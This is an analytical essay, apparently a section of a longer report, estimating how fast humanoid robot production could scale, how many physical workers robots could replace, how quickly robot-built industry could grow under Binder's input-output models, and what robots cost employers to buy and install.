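Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reaches a figure about a hundred times higher by supposing that the world's car factories switch to making robots. They make about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each comes to 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so if the conversion wasted half the capacity, the same factories could make about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. Todd thinks this might take less than five years.

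Todd's estimate of 840 million humanoids is far higher than Denain and Rivière's 10 million robots, mostly because it measures production by weight, which treats a kilogram of robot as no harder to make than a kilogram of car. Building that many humanoids would take about 5 billion planetary reducers a year, roughly 1,700 times current world production, and would leave no capacity for making cars. Denain and Rivière's 10 million could be made in 20 large factories.

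Todd acknowledges the weak point, asks readers who know manufacturing for help, and says that a particular part, such as a sensor, could be the bottleneck. Todd calculates that, without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year, but thinks advanced AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. One reader replied that factories usually stop for lack of parts, that a robot's precise joints are more like chipmaking equipment than like a car, and that going from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. The point about parts has held up, but the 20-year estimate seems too pessimistic now that Chinese firms ship thousands of humanoids a quarter.

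Fremont is a small trial of Todd's idea. Tesla converted the building quickly, clearing the old car lines in less than seven weeks and putting most of the new line in place about five months after the old ones made their last car. The parts have caused more trouble. Lambert describes hands that break, components that do not line up during assembly, and suppliers that cannot maintain quality at volume. Musk told investors that Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens for its first electric cars from existing suppliers, but that for Optimus "there is no supply chain", according to a transcript from AllMind. Tesla therefore makes many of the parts itself. If it reaches a million robots a year, it alone will have doubled the ceiling implied by today's supply of reducers.

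Todd's estimate is still useful because it shows that the world has plenty of metal, floor space and assembly workers for building robots. How soon the robots could be built depends on how quickly their precision parts can be made.

### Ten million robots a year, counted in workers

Ten million humanoids a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, is about 190,000 a week. How many workers they could replace depends on how many hours each robot works. A robot as fast and as good as a human worker replaces one full-time worker if it works 40 hours a week, and three if it works 120, which still leaves 48 hours a week for charging and repairs.

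Denain and Rivière say only that "billions" of people do physical work. If a fifth of the world's 3.5 billion workers do screen work, as in the estimate for agents, about 2.8 billion do at least some physical work. In the United States, about 61 million jobs, or 38 percent, are mainly physical. The table shows how long it would take to replace half of each group's working hours if every robot went to that group and none wore out.

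| Work to replace | One shift per robot | Time at 10 million a year | Three shifts per robot | Time at 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the hours of a US physical occupation with 3 million workers | 1.5 million robots | 8 weeks | 0.5 million robots | under 3 weeks |
| Half of mainly physical US work | 30 million robots | 3 years | 10 million robots | 1 year |
| Half of the world's physical work | 1.4 billion robots | 140 years | 470 million robots | 47 years |

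If factories built 10 million robots a year, one large occupation could just meet the test for displacement within weeks, but only if its employers received nearly all the world's robots and could put them to work on arrival. At the late-2026 rate of about 16,000 a quarter, it would take almost eight years to build even the half million robots needed if each worked three shifts a day. For the world as a whole, the timing depends on which production estimate is right. At Todd's estimate of a billion a year, robots would cover half of all physical work in about 17 months, or in less than six months if each worked three shifts.

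For the first three months after the software becomes good enough, the robots already built matter more than the ones still to come. Counterpoint's figures imply that makers shipped about 54,000 humanoids from the start of 2025 to the end of September 2026. If a software update made them all as capable as a person, they could replace 54,000 to 160,000 workers, less than 0.3 percent of the mainly physical jobs in the United States. There might still be only about 200,000 humanoids by the end of 2027. Better software could also get more out of the millions of robotic arms already in factories, but most are fixed in place and already in use.

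If output of humanoid robots grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, factories would make about 7.5 million over those three years, which is less than one year's output at the final rate. Working three shifts a day, these robots could replace about 22 million people, or less than 1 percent of the world's physical workers.

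Robots also wear out. Todd assumes that one working around the clock lasts three years. If production stayed at 10 million a year, the number in use would level off at 30 million. With each robot covering three shifts, they could replace 90 million workers, or about 3 percent of those who do physical work. To displace most physical workers, production would have to keep growing well beyond 10 million a year, or the robots would have to last much longer.

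### Whether the machines could do the work

These sums give each robot credit for a full worker's output. Binder has examined what physical work would actually demand of a machine, starting from the occupations that an economy would need in order to build more machines, such as construction, metalworking and equipment repair. Binder split these occupations into tasks and weighted each task by the number of people who do it:

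- More than half of the work needs no body. Much of it is paperwork, data collection and coordination that someone could do remotely, and some would disappear along with the human workforce.
- Another 6 percent consists of operating machines such as cars and cranes, where AI could take over the controls with the help of added sensors.
- About 8 percent is looking, measuring and judging, which mostly calls for cameras and instruments.
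- The remaining 33 percent needs movement and manual dexterity. Half of this is in factories, 32 percent is outdoor work, and 18 percent is maintenance and repair.

The breakdown is encouraging for anyone who wants to automate heavy industry, but it covers only part of physical work. Binder leaves out waiters, carers, doctors and most other service workers because an economy that existed only to build machines would not need them. Robots would have to replace these workers too before most physical workers lost their jobs, and many of them handle people, food or fabric, which are harder to handle than steel.

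The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that machines will manage even the dexterous third soon. He argues that no robot hand has shown much dexterity in general use, and that today's humanoids will not learn it, because human dexterity depends on touch. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which designers of current robots do not try to reproduce.

Binder accepts that robot hands are far behind human hands, but argues that most tasks do not need a hand like ours. People with numb fingertips are clumsy but can still lift a full glass without spilling it. People with arm amputations farm, weld and work in construction using a split hook, which has two rigid fingers on a cable and gives almost no sense of touch. A robot also does not need to grip every tool, because an engineer can mount some tools, such as a welding torch, directly on its arm. In recordings of people steering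 robots by remote control, simple grippers do a wide range of household and tabletop tasks. These recordings are good evidence of what robot bodies can do, since a person supplies the intelligence that the software lacks.

Recent progress supports Binder to some extent. In 2025 Benjie Holson, who had worked on robots at Google for eight years, published a set of manipulation tasks thought to be beyond current systems. Within a few months the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them, using cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since set harder tasks, which no robot has completed. Binder concedes that machines would struggle with floppy things such as cables, and with work done by feel, such as reaching a connector behind a panel. Binder guesses that if everything had to run without people today, machines would fail at a few percent of the tasks and do a larger share awkwardly.

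Binder's examples show that a crude hand can do a job, but not that it can work as fast as a person. The remote-controlled humanoids in published videos are slow and clumsy, and they rarely do anything forceful. A robot that works three shifts at half a person's speed replaces one and a half workers instead of three, which doubles all the times in the table above.

Part of Binder's reply also relies on redesign. Builders can design a new factory with connectors that a machine can join and modules it can swap, which avoids much of the fiddly work. Existing workplaces would have to be altered first, and a similar need to rebuild was one of the main reasons electric motors spread slowly. Brooks's objection is therefore stronger for the next few years, and for jobs in old buildings, than for an industry built from scratch.

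The dispute also affects how many robots factories can make. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, according to Denain and Rivière. If most makers did the same, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers, and today's supply would be enough for only about 170,000 humanoids a year instead of 500,000. Robots with simple grippers would avoid the shortage. Denain and Rivière expect the first large orders to come from logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing, where such grippers are often good enough. Kitchens, care homes and repair work would probably have to wait for more complicated machines, which would also be scarcer.

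## How fast industry could grow if robots built robots

At 10 million humanoids a year, factories would need about 50 years or more to make enough robots for half of the world's physical work. That estimate assumes people run the factories. If robots could do the factory work too, each batch could help make the next, and a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. Growth would instead depend on how quickly existing factories, machines and power stations could be used to build more.

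In the essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates how fast industry could grow if robots built robots. Binder starts by assuming that machines can already do every job, while production methods otherwise stay as they are today.

### The fastest rate at which industry could copy itself

The estimate uses input-output tables, which list what goes into each industry's output, such as the electricity, ore and machining needed to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder used the 2017 US tables, which cover about 400 industries.

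The calculation is easiest to follow in an economy with only one product, which serves as both raw material and machinery. Suppose it takes 90 cents' worth of machinery to make a dollar's worth of the product each year. Of each dollar produced, 45 cents is used as materials and 5 cents replaces worn-out machines. The remaining 50 cents can become new machinery, so the stock of machinery grows at a rate of 50 ÷ 90, or 0.56 a year. Because new machinery starts producing during the year, the economy is 75 percent larger after twelve months, and it doubles in about 15 months.

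A real economy can't turn spare shoes into lathes, so its surplus has to come in the right mix. Binder therefore writes the same balance for every industry at once:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. For each dollar of yearly output, A lists the materials an industry uses up, D the replacements for its worn-out capital, and B the capital it needs. The maximum growth rate is the largest g at which all the industries can expand together. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

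Binder calculates that g would be 0.61 a year if labour were free. Including the cost of robots, at $30,000 each, and the computing to run them lowers g to 0.56, the same as in the example. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in 2.1 years. A coarser calculation for other rich countries, excluding Britain and Ireland because their data are distorted, gives rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

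These rates are far above the few percent a year at which economies grow now. People currently consume about four-fifths of what they produce, Binder notes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them. The fastest-growing economy would consume nothing and would shift production towards machinery, which would rise from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output, and construction, which would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. Robots would make up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent, which is why their price matters so little.

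The figure of one doubling a year depends on how intensively the factories run and how much people consume. Each row below adds one more cost to those in the row above.

| Doubling time in years | Present working hours | Day and night, with normal maintenance | Every hour of the week, no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plus robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
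| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plus construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Plus consumption of roughly half of output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. Robots could do maintenance faster than people, but furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. With ordinary consumption, one to two years is therefore a fairer summary than one year.

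### Getting there from today's factories

These speeds apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. The United States would first have to build that industry. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long this would take, starting with a simple model.

Let K be the capital of a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, so that it grows at rate g. The old economy produces Y a year and hands over a share f of it as investment. Then

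dK/dt = gK + fY.

If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (fY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Let k be the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. The automated sector produces as much as the old economy once K reaches kY, which happens after

t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gk ÷ f).

About 13 percent of US GDP goes into buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder treats this as the upper limit for f. With g at 0.56 and k assumed to be 3, the formula gives 4.7 years, close to Binder's figure of about five. Cutting investment 130-fold, to 0.1 percent of GDP, raises the time only to about 13 years (Binder puts it at about twelve), because the sector's own growth soon contributes far more than outside investment. The time is more sensitive to the growth rate, since halving g while keeping f at 13 percent raises it from 4.7 to 7.2 years.

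The simple model treats all output as interchangeable. Binder's fuller model divides the economy into 71 industries and finds the fastest expansion possible without reducing people's consumption. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what the boom would need. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow the slowest of the industries that matter for growth. They are already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare output to redirect towards them, and power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of electricity they sell. Binder uses utilities to measure the size of the whole economy because every other industry needs energy.

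At present working hours, utilities take 4.3 years to double, 6.2 to quadruple and 7.7 to reach eight times their starting size. Running everything day and night shortens these times to 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9 years, because existing factories produce more before anyone builds new ones. Construction delays lengthen the times again. The next table gives utilities' doubling time if everything runs day and night.

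| Share of output saved and invested | No construction delay | Average delay of half a year | Average delay of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Saving more than about 70 percent of output does not speed up growth any further, because the industries that make machinery cannot expand any faster. The second doubling is quicker than the first, taking another 2.3 years with half of output saved and a half-year delay. Tearing down unneeded buildings for their parts would save a few months at most, since much of the country's existing capital is housing and people are using most of the rest.

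All these times are counted from when machines can do every job. Binder concedes that investors might hesitate and that the first automated building sites would be slow, which would lengthen the times. The economy might also have moved a long way towards automation by then, shortening them.

### What the first years would mean for workers

In the day-and-night version, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Factories run by people might make almost as many in the first four years. Denain and Rivière's plausible case implies about 7.5 million humanoids in the first three years of a rush and at least 10 million more in the fourth. Having robots build robots would therefore matter mostly after the fourth year.

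Twenty million robots working three shifts could work about as many hours as everyone in a mainly physical job in the United States. In Binder's model, however, the robots build factories and power stations, and their number is based on what heavy industry needs, not on how many could be made. Using them in shops and hospitals instead would displace more people but slow industrial growth.

The early years of such a boom might create physical jobs. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction work, so that idle factories reopen and, plausibly, employ more people for a time. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe a similar period as the first of three stages. AI would already do the screen work, but robots would be scarce, so people would do physical work under its direction. A worker might wear a phone camera and get advice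 on each step, while the AI coordinated the whole site.

Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, "within a few years" according to Forethought's summary. They multiply a factor of two for better workers by three for better-run firms and two for people who move from screen jobs. Each factor is a rough guess. The factor of three assumes that every firm could match the best ones, although part of their lead may come from advantages that better management cannot copy. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder attributes only about a third of the gap between the best and worst factories to causes that AI could remove, such as poor management, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement error. A tenfold gain therefore looks too high, but even a much smaller one would mean that many displaced office workers could find physical work before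 the robots arrived, if they wanted it.

### Metals, oil and chips

Growth this fast would soon strain the supply of raw materials. An economy growing at 3.5 percent a year becomes about 30 times larger in a century. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, doubts that the world has enough of the resources it now uses to support that much growth. An economy that doubled every year would grow that much in five years.

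Iron and aluminium ores are plentiful, and Binder estimates that poorer deposits of all metals together would lower g by only about 0.02 during the first few doublings. Copper is scarcer, and the average ore mined has already fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. In an economy ten times larger, miners would be close to digging ore in which copper no longer forms separate grains and takes vastly more energy to extract. Binder admits that the cost estimates probably fail at that point, well short of Morris's 30-fold economy, but points out that aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

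Oil would run out first, since building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. In the day-and-night case, switching to nuclear power would lower g from 0.79 to 0.50, and switching to solar panels with batteries would lower it to 0.45, so doublings would take about a year and a half. The solar figure is too favourable because it allows for only four hours of storage, which Binder agreed was not enough when a reader objected in the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Morris is therefore right that the world could not simply scale up what it has now, but judging by these calculations, changing the energy supply would slow growth rather than end it.

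A shortage of one complex product could slow growth more. Another reader thought advanced chips might be the bottleneck, because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder doubts this, because chips are a small part of the capital required and extra investment can make up for long waits. But he accepts that the tables might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry, which is the method's weakest point. In the 71-industry version, for example, the precision gears that now limit humanoid production are part of machinery, which doubles within months. Binder's times are best read as the fastest that industry as a whole could expand if no part fell far behind.

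### Why doublings every few weeks would come late

Davidson and Hadshar's second stage is the fully autonomous robot factory, and they also expect the number of robots to double about once a year at first. One of their two methods compares the value US factories produce with the capital they own. A dollar of manufacturing capital yields about 48 cents of value a year, so it would take about two years to reproduce itself, and they expect better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting this method, so their agreement with Binder is weaker support than two independent estimates would be.

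If the number of robots doubles every year, it grows by only 19 percent in three months. Robots that build robots would therefore do little to displace workers within weeks of the first capable machine, unless their number could double much faster.

Some of the extra speed could come from methods that already exist. Firms with no human workers could eliminate offices and payroll departments. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and go back to some of the methods of 1947, which used more labour and less equipment. Binder estimates that changes like these would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

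Going much faster is difficult because new machinery has to be delivered and installed before it produces anything. If capital could reproduce itself at a rate a with no delay, and the delay is L years, the actual growth rate satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL).

If a is 1 and the delay is half a year, g is 0.70 and the economy doubles in about a year. Making the machinery ten times as productive raises g only to 2.65, so the economy doubles every three months. Doubling within weeks would require far shorter delays as well as far more productive machinery.

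Energy sets another limit. If today's solar panels powered everything, the electricity supply would take about 1.6 years to generate the energy that went into building it. For the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designed a system that could do so in about ten days. Its panels are thin plastic films that robots roll out on the ground and replace after a year, instead of modules that last 25 years. Once the factories and transport are included, the energy supply could double every ten days to a month. The system exists only on paper, and Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate the size of the factories. It relies on a type of solar cell that nobody has yet deployed at scale and on a battery catalyst that has run for only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also thinks that robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains than solar panels, could be slower to expand.

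Davidson and Hadshar use biology to reach a similar estimate. Their third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build larger things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to be a model for machines that could rebuild a modern economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. They therefore suggest days or weeks as the fastest that robots might ever double. The animals show that matter can organise itself this quickly, but no existing machine does so while also making steel, chips and medicines, and the animals don't show that anyone could design one.

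The order of events matters more for workers than the final speed. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles, as experience makes them cheaper to build. Suppose it takes three doublings, their figure for the economy as a whole, and the first doubling takes a year. After almost six years, the doubling time falls to 11 days and there are about 33,000 times as many robots as at the start. Starting from 20 million robots, that is about 80 for every person on Earth. But about 470 million robots, working in three shifts, could do half of the world's physical work, and there would be that many in the fourth year, when doublings still took six months. On these assumptions, most of the displacement that robots make possible comes before the fastest growth.

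This result depends on how quickly robots get cheaper, and Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy data on that. At the fastest rate in their range, the number of robots would be doubling every two weeks or less within two years, after growing only 32-fold.

Some critics think that even these estimates are too slow. Evolution does not select for the fastest possible way to copy a machine, so the breeding rate of flies may not be a limit. A reader of Binder's series proposed building everything at a fifth of its normal size, so that most industrial processes would run about five times faster, and then using the small factories to make full-sized ones. The reader estimated a doubling time of about five weeks, but called the analysis much cruder than Binder's. Binder's third part leaves out such redesigns because it considers only methods that industry has already used. Forethought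 also allows that AI might develop nanotechnology before there are many robots, in which case the slow early doublings would not happen. Nobody can rule this out, but a forecast that depends on it has to predict when nanotechnology will be invented, and the history of robot production is little help with that.

### Whether it would happen at all

Economists call growth explosive when world output rises by about 30 percent a year, which is roughly ten times the historical rate and doubles output every two to three years. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, explains why standard models predict that growth would accelerate if AI took over all labour. At present, a country that doubles its machines cannot also double its workers. With AI workers, it could double both, along with the researchers who find better methods, and output would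 more than double. Each round of growth would then make the next one faster. Binder's model leaves out the discovery of better methods, so its growth rate levels off, and in this respect it is more cautious.

Both arguments assume that machines can do all the work. Binder says that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that this will not happen, and that they may be right. The person who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, objected that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That is correct. The numbers are estimates of how long the expansion would take after full automation, and they can't be used to predict when full automation will come.

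Erdil and Besiroglu also leave open whether regulation or physical bottlenecks would hold growth back. The Foundation for American Innovation considers their review a useful thought experiment with limited methods. Models that treat all capital as the same are especially weak on bottlenecks. Binder's tables are coarse, but they improve on those models in this respect.

It is also unclear whether there would be enough demand for so much output. One reader of the series asked who would be buying a car every other day. Others replied that countries might build for an arms race, which has no natural end, and that owners of automated factories could expand them whether or not the public wanted more goods. These replies are less convincing for an ordinary economy under human control, which is what the reader had asked about. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American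 would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is between three and four doublings, enough to keep factories busy through most of the first decade.

Binder argues that a ban on the robots could not last, because a state or country that allowed them would soon be far richer and better armed than one that did not. This is a reasonable argument about the long run, but rivals would need several years to pull ahead even at the speeds Binder calculates, since the first doubling of the energy supply takes about four. A country could keep robots out of most of its workplaces for at least that long before the disadvantage became obvious.

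## What replacing workers costs and when it pays

Even where robots are legal and plentiful, an employer has little reason to buy one unless it saves more than it costs. The usual first check is the payback time:

payback time in hours = (price + installation) ÷ (worker's hourly cost × robot's speed − hourly running cost)

A speed of 1 means that the robot works as fast as a person.

In Binder's favourable example, a $30,000 robot does the work of someone who costs $30 an hour. It pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it works day and night. Each row below changes one more assumption and keeps the earlier changes. The running cost in the last row, which covers electricity, repairs and human help, is a guess.

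| Assumption | Total cost | Saved per hour | Hours to pay back | Time to pay back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's example, day and night | $30,000 | $30 | 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| One 40-hour shift a week | $30,000 | $30 | 1,000 | 25 weeks |
| Installation costs three times the robot | $120,000 | $30 | 4,000 | 100 weeks |
| Half human speed | $120,000 | $15 | 8,000 | 200 weeks |
| Running costs of $5 an hour | $120,000 | $10 | 12,000 | 300 weeks |

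Together, these changes make the payback time fifty times longer, though none of them is extreme. Working three shifts would bring the payback time in the last row back down to 100 weeks, but many workplaces close at night. Battery life also limits working hours. According to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), the home robot NEO runs for about four hours on a charge, and the maker of another humanoid, Apollo, handles a similar limit with battery packs that staff can swap.

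In one of the best-documented trials, Figure's humanoid robot loaded sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina for about 1,250 hours over eleven months, well short of continuous work. At that rate, Binder's 1,000 hours would take about 38 weeks. Even if the robot had worked as fast as a person throughout, it would have saved only $37,500 in wages at $30 an hour. A robot bought for production should work more hours than one on trial.

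### What robots and their installation cost

Order figures from the North American trade body A3 give a rough price for industrial robots, most of them arms. RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026) reports that companies ordered 36,766 robots for $2.25 billion in 2025, which works out to about $61,000 each. The average was about $65,000 in the first half of 2026, based on figures from I-Connect007. Collaborative robots, which limit their own force so they can work near people, cost about $37,000 each in the first nine months of 2025, based on orders reported by The Robot Report.

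Humanoid prices vary much more. *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* (Gonzales, 2026) lists public prices from $4,900 to $100,000, all for Unitree robots except the $20,000 NEO. List prices can mislead. Unitree's G1 starts at $13,500, but a fully specified one costs about $70,000 in the United States with tax, according to Interesting Engineering. Figure, Agility and most other makers of industrial humanoids publish no price. Bank of America estimated that the parts for a Chinese-built humanoid cost about $35,000 in 2025 and expects them to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Binder's figure of $30,000 is therefore plausible for a robot made in large numbers, but probably too low for an industrial one today.

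The robot is often the smaller part of the bill. Soska (2010), in *Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems*, puts it at around a quarter of the total and describes an aerospace company whose $100,000 robot ended up costing $400,000. The rest goes on things like grippers, safety fences, software, training and moving existing machines. Brown, in *How smaller firms can harness the potential of collaborative robots*, cites the MIT roboticist Julie Shah as saying that installation generally costs four to five times as much as the robot, which would raise the 100 weeks in the table to between 125 and 150.

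These ratios come from robots that engineers had to program for each task. A robot that could learn a job by watching someone do it, and use the tools already there, should cost much less to install. Installation costs also fall with experience. The head of Formic, which has put robots into more than 100 facilities, told the economist Helper (2026) that the company had cut the cost of deployment by about 60 percent. This is the company's own figure, but the same cut to the $120,000 bill would shorten the payback from 100 weeks to 40.

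Stieler (2026), a consultant who studies the firms that install robots, is more sceptical. Customers still need these firms to assess risks, connect other equipment and understand the process, even though collaborative robots were supposed to make the firms unnecessary. Smarter software could take over some of that work, but a new gripper or fence would still cost money.

### Why a profitable robot may go unbought

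MIT researchers visited 34 manufacturers with 500 or fewer employees in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona. Only one had bought robots in large numbers in the previous five years, and it had the money because a Japanese multinational had acquired it, according to Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find* (2021).

Helper told Congress in April 2026 that small manufacturers hesitate to buy robots because they struggle to finance them and worry about demand. Their margins are thin, so they have little cash of their own. Large banks find it too expensive to vet a small loan, while community lenders often cannot lend enough for a project that may cost more than $1 million. A payback time of 100 weeks depends on having 100 weeks of orders, and a firm that loses its main customer can lay off workers but still has to pay for the robot.

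Low wages further weaken the case for replacing workers. A quarter of the 9 million production workers in the United States earned less than $18 an hour in 2024. If taxes and benefits raised the cost of such a worker to $24 an hour, the 100 weeks would become 125.

Firms also keep old machines, as factory owners kept their steam engines, because running an old machine can cost less than buying and running a new one. Suppose an old machine makes parts for $12 each, including wages. An automated one makes them for $8, plus $6 per part to cover its purchase price. The owner keeps the old machine, because $12 is less than $14. A rival building a new factory has to buy one type or the other. If buying the old type adds $4 per part, its parts cost $16 each, and the automated machine is cheaper by $2. New plants can therefore automate years before old ones do.

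Wages are never paid off in this way, so the rule protects a worker's job only when a robot would need new machinery around it to do the work. That need is common today. The Robot Report describes large manufacturers struggling to connect robots to equipment that is 15 to 20 years old. A humanoid robot that could operate the old machine unmodified would only have to cost less than the person operating it.

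### Tractors and the value of waiting

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960, half a century after tractors began to spread. Many economists thought farmers had been too slow to switch. One estimated that in 1929, for every corn belt farmer who owned a tractor, there was another who should have bought one but had not.

Manuelli and Seshadri disagreed in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*. In their model, farmers can rent any machine, need no time to learn, and choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labour each year. Given actual prices and wages, the model produced roughly the same slow S-curve as the historical record.

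One reason tractors spread slowly was that early ones were poor. Their quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. The other reason was wages. Horses needed more labour than tractors did, so switching saved less money when wages were low. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled only in the 1940s. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model gives about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s than there actually were. Farmers kept investing in new horses while the total number of horses fell.

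The match is partly built in, because Manuelli and Seshadri adjusted farm productivity to make total output fit the data. The model also predicts too steep a fall in the number of horses after 1940. But Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, also traces much of the delay to the tractor itself. Early tractors could do only a few jobs. They spread quickly for those jobs, but had to become more versatile before they could spread further.

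If this is right, the tractor's slow adoption is a poor guide to how quickly employers would adopt a robot that is cheap and versatile from the start. Manuelli and Seshadri mention that cash machines replaced bank tellers in India rather quickly, and in a preliminary analysis, they attribute much of this to the price of the machines relative to wages. Falling wages could also slow the adoption of robots. If AI pushed office workers into physical jobs, pay in those jobs might fall, and robots would take longer to pay for themselves.

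A fast fall in prices gives buyers another reason to hesitate, because a machine bought today will soon be worth much less. The cost of owning one for a year is

price today − (value after a year ÷ (1 + interest rate)).

A $30,000 robot that loses a tenth of its usefulness each year costs about $4,300 to own for the first year if interest is 5 percent and new robots stay at the same price. According to Interesting Engineering, Unitree's average humanoid price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, or roughly 47 percent a year, though some of that was probably a shift to smaller models. If prices kept falling that fast, owning the $30,000 robot for the first year would cost about $16,300.

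Leaving interest aside, waiting a year to buy a robot makes sense if its price will fall by more than the wages it would save that year. If the price falls 47 percent a year, waiting makes sense when the payback time is longer than about 2.1 years. An employer with a payback time of 25 weeks should buy at once, while one with a payback time of 200 weeks should wait.

That calculation assumes that all the costs, including installation, fall at the same rate. If installation stayed at $90,000, waiting would save only $14,000 on the robot, while even a half-speed robot working one shift would save about $31,000 in wages. The prospect of a much better model may then be a stronger reason to wait than the falling price, and Gonzales lists it among the risks of buying now.

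Renting moves this risk to the robot's owner, who will try to charge for it in the rent. NEO costs $499 a month to rent or $20,000 to buy, so a renter would pay the full price in about 40 months. A rental contract that the customer can cancel still helps a small firm, because the firm doesn't need a large loan and can return the robot if orders stop.

### The bill for a whole country

The next table assumes the $30,000 robot, with installation costing three times as much as the robot. It also assumes that each robot works one shift a day at the speed of a person. Working three shifts would cut the figures to a third, and working at half speed would double them.

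| Work to replace in the United States | Robots needed | Robots alone | With installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the hours of a physical occupation with 3 million workers | 1.5 million | $45 billion | $180 billion |
| Half the hours of the 9 million production workers | 4.5 million | $135 billion | $540 billion |
| Half of mainly physical work | 30 million | $900 billion | $3.6 trillion |

If North American companies kept spending $2.25 billion a year on robots, as they did in 2025, they would need 20 years to pay for the robots in the first row and 400 years to pay for those in the last, excluding installation. Total US investment in buildings, equipment and housing, by contrast, is 13 percent of GDP, or roughly $4 trillion a year, though equipment is only part of that. Replacing half of mainly physical work would take most of one year's total investment. Binder's fastest scenarios avoid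 this constraint by assuming that the country saves at least half of its output.

The AI boom shows how much companies can spend when they expect large returns. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year. Three months of spending at this rate would cover the first row of the table, a year would cover the second, and about five years would cover the third.

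Spending on this scale could therefore replace half the hours worked in one large occupation within three months, if the robots existed. The money would be harder to raise than the comparison suggests. Four very profitable companies account for the AI spending, whereas thousands of employers would have to pay for the robots, unless a few large firms bought them and rented them out. A rush of orders would also raise the price of robots and what installers charge.

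### When investors become cautious

Even the largest companies depend on investors' patience. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reported in early November that investors were watching for the first returns on spending that had nearly tripled in two years. Shares in companies tied to AI fell sharply that autumn.

When share prices fall, raising money becomes more expensive for companies. They have to give up more ownership to raise the same amount from new shares, and lenders may demand higher interest. If an employer borrows $120,000 for an installed robot and repays it over five years at 5 percent interest, the payments are about $27,700 a year. A half-speed robot that saves $31,200 a year in wages is then worth buying if it costs little to run. At 15 percent, the payments rise to about $35,800 and the robot loses money. A full-speed robot saves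 $62,400 and is worth buying at either rate, so higher interest rates mainly prevent purchases that would have been only slightly profitable.

The share falls do not yet show that AI companies will build less. The four companies' spending plans had slipped only slightly by late October, and Fitzgerald attributes Microsoft's $5 billion cut to late deliveries of capacity from other firms. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also reports strong demand. But both reports date from the end of October, and plans could have changed since. The share falls would probably affect robot start-ups and AI laboratories that rely on outside investors sooner than companies with large profits.

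### Renting AI for screen work

An employer who replaces screen workers does not have to buy the chips, because the AI provider, or the cloud company behind it, pays for them and charges by use. Li and Bye's revenue figures give two estimates of the price, $18 and $45 an agent-hour. At $18, an agent that matches a $30-an-hour clerk saves $12 an hour, so a firm that spends $50,000 preparing agents to replace ten clerks gets the money back in about ten weeks of office hours. At $45, the firm never gets it back, because the agents cost more than the clerks.

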